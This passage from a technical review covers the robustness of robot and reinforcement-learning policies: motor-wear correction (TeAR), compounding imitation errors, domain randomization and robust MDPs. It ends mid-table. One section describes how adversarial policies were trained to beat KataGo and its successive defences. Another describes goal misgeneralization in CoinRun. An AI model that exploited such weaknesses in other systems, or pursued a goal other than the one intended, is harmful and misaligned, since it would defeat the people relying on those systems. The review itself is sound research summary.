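In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) used imitation to train policies for a two-armed robot to fold clothes, scoop food into a bowl and put vegetables in a pot. Sagar and Senanayake report that Kim, Finn and Liang saw the robot's success drop sharply between training and a re-evaluation weeks later, and attributed the drop to wear in a small number of joints. Sagar and Senanayake give neither the size of the drop nor any measurements of the joints. Lighting and camera positions can also change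 over several weeks, so this is only weak evidence that wear caused the drop.

The two reports are compatible because the robots worked very differently. The arm in the testing station finished each small movement before the policy chose the next, so the policy could detect and correct a shortfall. The two-armed robot carried out 25 commands, a second of movement, before its policy received a new observation. Its tasks were also more delicate. Folding a shirt requires both hands to arrive in the right place together, whereas human judges counted the drawer as open once it had moved 1.5 cm. These differences may explain why wear seemed to affect one robot and not the other, but testing this would require an experiment on the same arms.

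### Correcting commands with motor readings

Sagar and Senanayake developed Telemetry-Aware Action Rectification (TeAR), which adjusts a frozen policy's commands before they reach the robot's controller. It uses the temperature, current and voltage that most standard servo motors already report. They tested it mostly in simulation, and most of their policies learned from demonstrations.

To simulate how stressed motors behave, Sagar and Senanayake assign each joint a capacity for each of the three readings, where 1 means full strength. Capacity falls linearly between the two points in this table. Current and voltage are normalized values rather than amperes and volts.

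| Reading | Capacity starts to fall | Lowest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | above 43°C | 0.05 at 75°C |
| Current | above 0.60 | 0.10 at 1.00 |
| Voltage | below 0.90 | 0.10 at 0.50 |

The model averages each capacity over a group of joints, multiplies the three averages and scales the policy's command by the result. One group of joints determines how far the hand moves, and an overlapping group determines how far it turns. The gripper keeps its full strength. Heat and low voltage also add random noise, and high current adds a ripple.

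The capacities multiply, so moderate stresses combine into a severe one. If every joint is halfway down all three lines, the capacities are 0.525, 0.55 and 0.55, and their product is 0.16. The simple controller from the start of this section would cover only 8% of the remaining distance per step and be 66 mm from its target after five steps.

TeAR tries to undo this loss. For each component of the policy's command a, it computes

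corrected command = clip(γa + δ, −1, 1)

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range the controller accepts. A small neural network chooses the gain γ, between 0.25 and 1.75, and the offset δ, between −0.30 and 0.30, from the policy's command, the robot's state and the motor readings. A gate closes when the temperature is at most 42°C, the current at most 0.60 and the voltage at least 0.90. With the gate closed, γ is exactly 1 and δ exactly 0, so a robot with normal readings behaves as it did before.

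Sagar and Senanayake trained the network on commands from recorded demonstrations, paired with random motor readings that ranged from normal to severe. The network learned to output the original command divided by the capacity. At a capacity of 0.5, for example, a command of 0.4 becomes 0.8, and the arm moves by 0.4 as intended. No correction of this kind can restore a weakened arm's fastest movements, because the controller accepts commands of at most 1. At the same capacity, a command of 0.8 would have to become 1.6, but it is capped at 1 and the arm moves by only 0.5.

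The table shows success rates for four of the 18 combinations of policy and task. In each stressed column, the first figure is for the uncorrected policy and the second is for the policy with TeAR.

| Policy and task | No stress | Hot | High current | Low voltage | All three, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, lifting | 100% | 40% → 78% | 13% → 54% | 17% → 81% | 16% → 92% |
| OpenVLA, lifting | 100% | 50% → 65% | 10% → 55% | 40% → 40% | 95% → 98% |
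| HBC, threading | 85% | 3% → 37% | 1% → 4% | 1% → 14% | 0% → 63% |
| BCQ, stacking | 92% | 28% → 52% | 3% → 1% | 11% → 1% | 10% → 69% |

Without correction, the losses can be very large and are hard to predict. GR00T-N1.5 and OpenVLA both lifted the object every time on a healthy arm, but under the same moderate combination of stresses, one fell to 16% and the other only to 95%. A policy trained with BCQ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from recordings, lost about as much as the imitation policies did. This result covers only one algorithm, but it doesn't suggest that training by reward protects a policy against weak motors.

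These figures show how policies respond when their movements shrink. Sagar and Senanayake did not fit the capacity lines to any particular motor, so the figures do not show how much capacity a real arm loses at 60°C.

With TeAR, average success under stress rose for all 18 combinations, by between 4 and 45 percentage points. Success fell in some individual conditions, such as BCQ under low voltage. The network's design also matters, but different designs did best in different tests. In one comparison on a single policy, seven alternative networks with the same training recipe raised average success under stress by between 0 and 6 percentage points, compared with 18 for the standard network. In another, a separately trained version with a simpler network succeeded in 41% of attempts under stress, compared with 35% for the standard version.

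In the earlier tests, the simulated motors followed the same capacity lines that TeAR learned from, which real motors will not do. Sagar and Senanayake therefore ran a mismatch test with eight new sets of curves, some bent or S-shaped. They compared TeAR with a simple inverse, which divides each command by the capacity the original straight lines predict.

| Method | Success in the mismatch test |
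|---|---|
| Uncorrected policy | 25.6% |
| Simple inverse | 30.6% |
| TeAR | 31.8% |

Each method made 1,920 attempts, but the results are uncertain because there were only eight sets of curves. The 95% interval for TeAR's advantage is −0.1 to 11.2 percentage points over the uncorrected policy and −3.3 to 6.1 over the simple inverse. TeAR probably helps even when its model of the motors is wrong, but there is no good evidence that its neural network does better overall than the inverse, which is just a division. However, TeAR improved the average for all four policies, while the inverse made two of them worse.

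Sagar and Senanayake also tried TeAR on a real, low-cost arm, which they heated by making it work under load. Each figure is out of 20 attempts to lift a cube:

| Condition | Uncorrected | With TeAR |
|---|---|---|
| Cool, below 45°C | 20 | 20 |
| Shoulder above 50°C | 15 | 17 |
| Shoulder and wrist above 50°C | 14 | 17 |

These results are stronger evidence that heat reduces success than that TeAR helps. If heat made no difference, a split as uneven as 20 successes against 14 would arise only about once in 50 experiments, but TeAR's gains of two and three successes could easily be chance.

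TeAR is also much better suited to heat than to wear. If a gear wears down while temperature, current and voltage stay normal, the gate remains closed and the policy's command goes through unchanged. Detecting such a fault requires comparing the movement the policy requested with the movement the arm made. In simulation, Sagar and Senanayake tested an adaptive controller that makes this comparison, and it raised one policy's average success under stress by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for TeAR. However, the simulator gave that controller exact feedback on how the arm had responded, which a real robot would have to estimate from possibly worn sensors.

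## States the policy never learned to handle

Changed surroundings and worn hardware cause much of their harm by leading a policy into unfamiliar states, which are unlike any it encountered often enough in training to learn a good response. Even when neither has changed, a policy can reach such states because its small errors accumulate. In a contest, an opponent may deliberately steer it into them.

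Many unfamiliar states are harmless because the right action is the same as in some familiar state. In the others, the policy still acts, and its output often doesn't show that it has no basis for that action.

### Why a network always produces an action

A neural network multiplies the numbers in an observation by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this over several layers. Any observation of the right size therefore produces an output, even an image from a camera that has fallen over and points at the ceiling. If the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, the last step usually converts a score for each action into probabilities that add up to 1. The list has no "don't know" option unless the designers add one and train the policy to use it.

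The probabilities can become more extreme as observations move further from the training data. Suppose a policy chooses between turning left and turning right, and the score for left exceeds the score for right by half the reading from one sensor. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives left a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−reading/2)). This is 88% at a reading of 4, the highest in training. If a faulty sensor reports 20, the probability rises to 99.995%, although no training example supports turning left at that reading.

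Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the return from each state. Training corrects these estimates only in the states the agent visits. Suppose the cleaning robot never went more than 10 metres from its dock in training, and its estimate at a distance of x metres is

V(x) = 10 − x + c · max(0, x − 10)

The last term is a common building block of neural networks. It is zero at every distance the robot visited, so the weight c has no effect on the training error, and training leaves c at its initial value. At 15 metres, the estimate is −5 if c is 0, 5 if c is 2, and 45 if c is 10.

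Real networks are less arbitrary than this because the same weights affect familiar and unfamiliar states. Their extrapolations are often sensible, but they haven't been checked against data. While an agent is still learning, it tends to correct estimates that are too high, because it goes to the promising state and receives less reward than predicted. A frozen policy that uses value estimates to choose its actions can make the same mistake every time.

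### How small errors accumulate

The best-known analysis of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied policies that learn to predict an expert's actions in the states the expert visited, a method known as behaviour cloning. Suppose such a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the expert's states, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, its expected total cost J(π) satisfies

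J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π*) is the expert's cost. One factor of T arises because a longer task has more opportunities for a first mistake. The other arises because the policy may then be in states the expert never visited, where ε says nothing about its error rate, and may go on making mistakes until the end.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes this intuition precise. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a policy that never recovers incurs a loss on each of the T − t + 1 steps from then through step T. If the cleaning robot has a 1% chance per step of leaving familiar states, it has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying in them for 100 steps and a 63% chance of leaving at least once. The table shows the resulting loss if each step in an unfamiliar state adds 1.

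| Steps in the task | Chance of leaving familiar states | Expected cost if the robot never recovers | Expected cost if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 39% | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 87% | 114.3 | 2.0 |

If the robot cannot recover from a mistake, doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 almost quadruples the number of steps it loses. The growth slows in longer tasks because the robot cannot lose more steps than the task contains. At 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 100, well above the 37 steps actually lost.

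Recovery therefore matters as much as the error rate. Ross and colleagues showed that if a policy has error rate ε in the states it visits *itself*, the bound improves to

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their algorithm, DAgger, repeatedly runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, and retrains on all the data collected, so the policy learns what to do after its own mistakes. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

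The bound now grows in proportion to T, but only if u stays small, as it does when the robot drifts towards a wall and the expert can steer it back within a few steps. If the robot falls down the stairs, the expert can't recover, so u is close to T and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that algorithms that can query the expert, such as DAgger, do no better than behaviour cloning in the worst case.

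Later work has shown that the T² bound is too high for some problems and too low for others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) found that behaviour cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer if the training objective is suitable and the total payoff for a task stays within a fixed range. In the paper's experiments, the gap between behaviour cloning and the expert also did not grow with task length.

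Small errors can matter much more in physical movement. If each step multiplies an existing position error by 1.1, an error of 0.1 mm grows to 1.4 metres after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure cannot by itself prevent such exponential growth. It studies two other remedies: collecting more exploratory demonstrations and having the policy commit to short sequences of actions. Committing to sequences may make a policy slower to correct for worn joints, the problem suspected in the two-armed robot described earlier.

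### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Errors can accumulate the same way in reinforcement learning, but there is usually no expert to compare the policy with, so the error rate ε does not apply directly. A reasonable substitute is the chance, at each step, that the agent leaves the states where the policy performs well.

A policy that learned by acting has an advantage over one that copied recordings, because it made its own mistakes in training, received the resulting rewards and had a chance to learn to recover, much as a policy trained with DAgger does. Policies trained with offline reinforcement learning lack this advantage.

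The advantage also depends on the environment staying the same. Suppose the cleaning robot has a 0.1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step on tiles, and a 1% chance on carpet. Over 100 steps, its chance of leaving them at least once is about 10% on tiles and 63% on carpet. What it learned about recovery may also fail on carpet, since it practised on tiles.

The 63% figure also depends on the risk being the same at every step and independent of earlier steps. Real risks are often concentrated in particular places. If one awkward doorway causes all the failures, a route through it may fail nearly every time, while a route that avoids it is safe at any length. The risk could average 1% per step both in that building and in one where every step is equally risky.

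### Opponents that find the weak spots

An opponent can search for the unfamiliar states that are worst for a policy, whereas accidents and wear lead to such states only by chance. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) chooses starting states to make trained agents fail. It attributes the failures to unreasonable behaviour on unfamiliar observations, and suggests training in more varied environments.

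The best-documented case is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Players of Go capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned through reinforcement learning in games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. By a later estimate, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

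In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo through general skill. The rules of Go were the same, but the opponent's policy had changed, which for KataGo is a shift in the transition dynamics. This opponent produced positions that KataGo had not learned to evaluate.

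KataGo's value estimates were badly wrong in these positions. For most of a typical lost game, the network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on the program's own confidence would have detected the problem too late.

More search helped KataGo only a little, probably because the search relies on the same faulty estimates. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

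An attacker does not need access to the program it targets. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

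KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the network using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. The table shows how often the attacker won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary.

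| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | The same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
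| | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| | The same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring attack trained against it | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one back, but it cannot, because that move would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the moves forbidden by this rule as part of its input.

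In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender against it. Each defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but did not learn a general rule about rings. Changing the ring's size or the stones inside it was enough to defeat the final version. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle.

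KataGo's developer had proposed that the program's convolutional network might fail to follow a long ring because it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. For their last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was equally vulnerable, so they now suspect KataGo's training method. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore positions with long rings.

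With the defences in place, attacks took more compute to find, and the separately trained attack on the nine-round defender almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But none of the defences made the program safe from an attacker who can keep practising against a frozen copy.

These win rates measure how badly a policy does in its worst states, but they don't show how often it will reach those states by accident. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. The results are most relevant to policies that face people or programs with something to gain from their failure, and less relevant to changes like hardware wear, which don't target a policy's weaknesses.

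The earlier win rates also come from older networks, so they do not apply directly to the stronger transformer networks that KataGo's public training project began switching to in August 2026. However, Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed, which is a reason not to expect the new design to be enough by itself.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

KataGo lost because it misjudged positions, although its moves were still directed at winning. A policy can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues (2022) with distinguishing this failure, called goal misgeneralization, from capability misgeneralization, in which the agent loses its competence.

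Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it for the test, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the far right.

The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, but running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level. Both goals therefore fit the training data equally well, just as different value estimates at 15 metres fit the cleaning robot's data. "Goal" here means a pattern of behaviour, and the agent need not have any inner representation of what it is trying to achieve.

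The two failures can overlap. Some planning agents propose intermediate targets and use an estimator to reject bad ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging whether a target is reachable depends on understanding the agent's abilities. A competence failure in the estimator can therefore lead the agent to pursue the wrong target.

Goal misgeneralization is hard to detect by watching for clumsy or erratic behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent still jumps at the right moments and avoids enemies, and most of its individual movements were common in training. An out-of-distribution detector might flag the coin's unusual position, but it could raise the same alarm for an agent that collected the coin. To tell the two agents apart, a monitor has to check whether the coin was collected. Similarly, an office robot that learned to visit desks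 rather than find messes would drive as smoothly as before, so somebody would have to check the floor for messes to detect the failure.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to maximizing average return. Suppose the coin is at the far right in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in 1%, and collecting it earns 1 point. A policy that always runs right and misses every coin elsewhere averages 0.99 points, while a policy that goes to the coin averages 1. Training that gets within 2% of the best possible average could produce either policy.

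A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. The policy that always runs to the right has a regret of 1 in every level with a displaced coin, however rare those levels are. A training method that brings the largest regret close to zero therefore cannot produce this policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves more generally that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes expected return, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret.

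Its experiments in small grid worlds partly support this. Domain randomization, which trains a policy across randomly varied environments, produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that choose training levels according to regret were more robust, though they did not always find a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret. They also need some levels in which the two goals lead to different results. The original CoinRun training levels do not meet this requirement, because running right and going to the coin both have zero regret in them.

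## Training for robustness, and what it leaves unsettled

Engineers can prepare a policy for change by training it in many different environments before launch. A policy scores better in some environments than in others, so engineers must decide which score training should raise. Domain randomization raises the average score, while a robust Markov decision process raises the lowest. Adversarial training also aims to raise low scores, which it finds by training a second program to make the task harder.

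### Averaging over sampled environments

In domain randomization, the simulator draws new settings for each training environment. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest

average over M ~ ν of J(π, M)

where J(π, M) is the policy's expected return in environment M, and ν is the distribution from which the simulator draws. The settings in *CrossBFM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with different bodies, are typical. The simulator multiplies motor strength by a number between 0.8 and 1.2, adds or removes up to 3 kg at the pelvis, sets the friction under the feet between 0.3 and 1.2, and shoves the robot every one to three seconds.

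Domain randomization has worked well on real robots. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), four-legged and humanoid robots that learned to move in simulation are now widely used in industry, and large-scale randomization has also produced policies that rotate objects in a real five-fingered hand.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomization or noise survived 95% of simulated runs under the same undisturbed conditions. Two policies trained and run with randomization survived 91% and 94%. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and fell immediately, even though they had done well in simulation.

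*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how badly chosen randomization ranges can make a legged robot unsafe. If the simulated loads are heavier than the real one, the policy may hold the body too high and tip over. If the simulated floor has too much friction, the policy learns to rely on grip that the real floor doesn't provide.

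### Maximizing the worst case

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent's interaction with its environment. It consists of states, actions, rewards and one fixed set of transition dynamics, P. A robust Markov decision process replaces P with an uncertainty set U, which contains all the dynamics the designer considers possible. The aim is to find the policy with the highest

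minimum over P in U of J(π, P)

If a policy's minimum expected return over a set of dynamics is 6, the policy has an expected return of at least 6 under all the dynamics in that set. Domain randomization provides no such guarantee, because a high average return can include some very low ones.

The robust Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

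Here V(s) is the best return the agent can guarantee from state s. The equation evaluates each action under the least favourable next-state probabilities in the set, then takes the maximum over actions. Without the "min", this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a single environment.

An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ at 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce it to 1% of its original size. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the first efficient ways of doing this.

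The method depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats as the main way to get efficient algorithms. Under this assumption, the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. In the strictest version, the worst cases for different actions in the same state are also independent of each other.

Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose the cleaning robot's route runs through two corridors, and a caretaker mops one of them each night but never both. The robot loses 10 points for crossing a wet corridor and 12 for taking a detour around both. Its true worst case through the corridors is a loss of 10, so it should use them. But a rectangular set that allows each corridor to be wet must also allow both to be wet at once. The worst case then becomes a loss of 20, so the robot takes the detour every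 night.

Motor strength raises the same problem. A worn motor is about equally weak in every state, but a rectangular set allows it to be weak only in the states where weakness does the most harm. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets quite conservative for this reason.

Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* cites a 2024 result that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow a general step-by-step solution. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that operators with the error-shrinking property don't exist for non-rectangular sets, so the repeated passes described above lose their guarantee. Finding the best robust policy for general sets is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely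 to exist.

### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) searched for the worst case by training a second policy, the adversary, to push a simulated robot off balance. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, for example, the adversary applied forces to the torso and both feet. Its reward was the negative of the robot's, so it learned which pushes lowered the robot's reward most.

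The robot's policy trains for a number of rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed robot policy, and the cycle repeats. Updating the adversary matters because a robot that always faced the same pushes might learn to resist only those.

The method is based on the idea that many changes in physics act like extra forces. More friction, for instance, resembles a force against the direction of movement. Policies trained this way also performed better when mass and friction changed, although the adversary only applied forces.

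The designer has to choose where the adversary can push and how hard. If the adversary is too weak, the robot learns little from it, and if it is too strong, the robot can never succeed. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary may learn faster than the robot, causing excessive disturbances and unstable training. KataGo's defenders also found that a policy that beats the adversary it trained against may still lose to a new one.

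### A fast gait and a careful gait

An invented example shows how the choice of objective affects the result. A walking robot can use a fast gait or a careful one, and its designers consider two conditions, full motor strength and 80% strength.

| Gait | Return at full strength | Return at 80% | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Careful | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

Domain randomization favours the fast gait if it samples the two conditions equally often, while a robust Markov decision process favours the careful one. If full strength makes up a share p of training, the fast gait averages 4 + 6p and the careful gait 6 + p, so the fast gait has the higher average only when p is above 0.4. Minimizing the largest regret also favours the fast gait, which is never more than 2 points behind the better option, while the careful gait can be 3 points behind.

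None of these calculations includes a strength of 60%. At that strength, the careful gait might still earn 5 or the robot might fall over, and the numbers in the table would be the same either way.

Now suppose the motor loses half a percentage point of strength per week. After 40 weeks it reaches 80%, the bottom of the trained range. It then drops below that range and reaches 60% after 80 weeks. The rate is invented, but the 80% limit is realistic. *CrossBFM* trains down to 80% of normal motor strength, and Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used the same limit in their standard training for TOCABI, a humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg.

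### From choosing the set to leaving it

The problem starts with having to choose the training conditions. Pinto and colleagues used an adversary partly because they considered it infeasible to list every parameter that might change. But an adversary with a fixed set of pushes also covers only some changes. For example, pushing a robot's feet cannot reproduce the effect of a dirty camera.

The simulator also limits which variations a robot can be trained on. Cha and colleagues showed that randomizing a simulator's physical settings has the same effect on the robot's motion as adding torques to its joints, and that the simulator's equations determine what form these torques can take. If the equations treat the joints as rigid, no combination of mass, friction and damping will reproduce the behaviour of springy joints.

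Engineers can also fit the ranges to recordings from the real robot, an approach that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses. This should produce more plausible conditions than guesswork, but recordings made before launch come from a new robot and contain little information about how its joints will behave after two years of use.

The designers could respond by making the set wider. In a robust Markov decision process, this can never raise the guaranteed return, because a minimum over more environments is either the same or lower. It may also change which policy wins. Suppose the designers add 60% strength to the gait example and consider a third gait, a slow shuffle:

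| Gait | 100% | 80% | 60% | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Careful | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Shuffle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The shuffle now has the best worst case. A new robot using it would earn 4 points instead of 7 from the first day, to prepare for a condition that arises in week 80. The gait with the best average also changes, from the fast one to the careful one.

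*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also warns that, in practice, a policy trained on widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the normal robot. For precise tasks, it recommends measuring the robot's dynamics first, randomizing only what remains uncertain, and testing the policy on settings not used in training.

The cost is not inevitable. Pinto and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average reward on four tasks even when nothing disturbed the robot in the test. Cha and colleagues also got better results from broader disturbances. For each training episode, they gave a small neural network random weights and let it add torques of up to 50 newton-metres to the joints, depending on the robot's state. Because the network isn't tied to the simulator's equations, it can produce a wider variety of disturbances than changes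 in friction or mass can. They compared this with standard domain randomization:

| Test | Domain randomization | Random torque networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ranges used in standard training | 94.1% success | 99.7% success |
| Simulation, ranges 10% wider | 89.5% success | 98.4% success |
| Simulation, springs added to the joints (target speed 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Real robot on a 6 cm gym mat | Fell in every case | Crossed in every case |

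A robustness guarantee applies only inside the set, but the first two rows suggest that a policy may still work just outside it. When settings varied in training went slightly out of range, policies trained with domain randomization lost fewer than five percentage points. They failed completely when the joints became springy or the floor became soft, neither of which training had covered. The distance from the trained range may therefore matter less than whether training varied that kind of condition at all. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to domain randomization, whose policies reached only 0.42 m/s in this simulator even without the springs.

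A mathematical bound limits how much return a policy can lose when the environment changes slightly, but the guarantee is too weak to help much. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a change shifts at most a share ε of the next-state probability in any state. The return can then fall by at most γε/(1 − γ)², or 9,900ε, from a possible maximum of 100. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points, ε would have to be about 0.001.

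Finally, the robot gets no signal when its conditions leave the set, because the set is part of the training setup and the frozen policy doesn't compare current conditions with it. The policy computes its actions the same way at 79% strength as at 81%.

Robustness can even make it harder to notice when the robot leaves the conditions covered in training. The careful gait's return falls by only 1 point during the first 40 weeks, or 0.025 per week if the decline is steady. An owner who watched only the return would have little reason to inspect the motor before week 40, and couldn't tell from the training results whether the gait would still be safe in week 41.

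### When the best policy is one that adapts

So far, the robot has had to use one gait for all 40 weeks. Suppose instead that it can switch, and that each gait's return falls linearly as the motor weakens from full strength to 80%. The two gaits are equally good at 88% strength, which the motor reaches in week 24. A robot that walks fast until then and carefully afterwards averages a return of 7.4 over the 40 weeks, compared with 7 for the fast gait alone and 6.5 for the careful one. To switch at the right time, the robot needs some way to estimate the motor's strength.

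Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, make a general argument for this kind of policy. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would be better.

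The map contains all the information the robot needs, but limited training leaves the robot uncertain how to read the map. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty by supposing that each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from those consistent with the training data, and that the agent can't see which one it is in. If the designer's initial beliefs about the possible environments are correct, the average return in this model equals the expected return after deployment.

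The best policy in this model generally needs memory, because past events give clues about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent names the item of clothing in a picture and keeps guessing until it is right. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess. They found that DQN learned to repeat the same answer even after it had been wrong.

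To see how much this can cost, suppose the agent gives a new picture a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress, that these chances are accurate, and that it has up to 100 guesses:

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 40 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed probabilities | 1.7 |
| Try shirt, then coat, then dress | 0.5 |

Only the last strategy requires memory. The random strategy does fairly well without memory because it eventually tries a different guess. Its best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 60%, 30% and 10%, so it guesses "dress" more often than dresses occur.

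Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a policy can be optimal in many of the possible environments and still do badly on average, and that the best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of them. Looking through the windows is an example, because reading the map correctly would always be more reliable. A robot might also take a cautious test step to find out how strong its motor is, although the step would waste time if the motor's strength were already known.

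Some problems have no good fixed response. Suppose a robot's steering error grows by 10% per step, and the policy corrects it by c times the error. With normal wiring, each step multiplies the error by 1.1 − c. If a repair has reversed the motor's wires, each step multiplies it by 1.1 + c. No single value of c keeps the error from growing in both cases. A policy with memory can make a correction, check whether the error shrank, and change direction if it didn't. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies sets of systems where no memoryless linear controller can stabilize every system, but a controller that uses recent history can.

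The experiments by Ghosh and colleagues are weaker evidence for memory than their theory. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them, and combines them into one policy that can still take any action that one of the four favours. It beat PPO on three of four video games and matched it on the other. The combined policy has no memory, so these results are better evidence for hedging between possible answers than for adapting to feedback.

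### Evidence from weak joints, failed thrusters and a raised table

In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested whether exposing a policy to faults in training is enough to make it robust to them. Their simulator reduces the strength of selected joints to 70%, 50%, 30% or zero. A separate network, HealthNet, estimates each joint's remaining strength from the last 10 observations and actions, and the policy receives these estimates along with its current observation. HealthNet learns from the true values, which the simulator provides only during training.

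The table shows average results on damaged robots. Cassie has two legs and Go2 has four.

| Task | Training without faults | Training with faults | Training with faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
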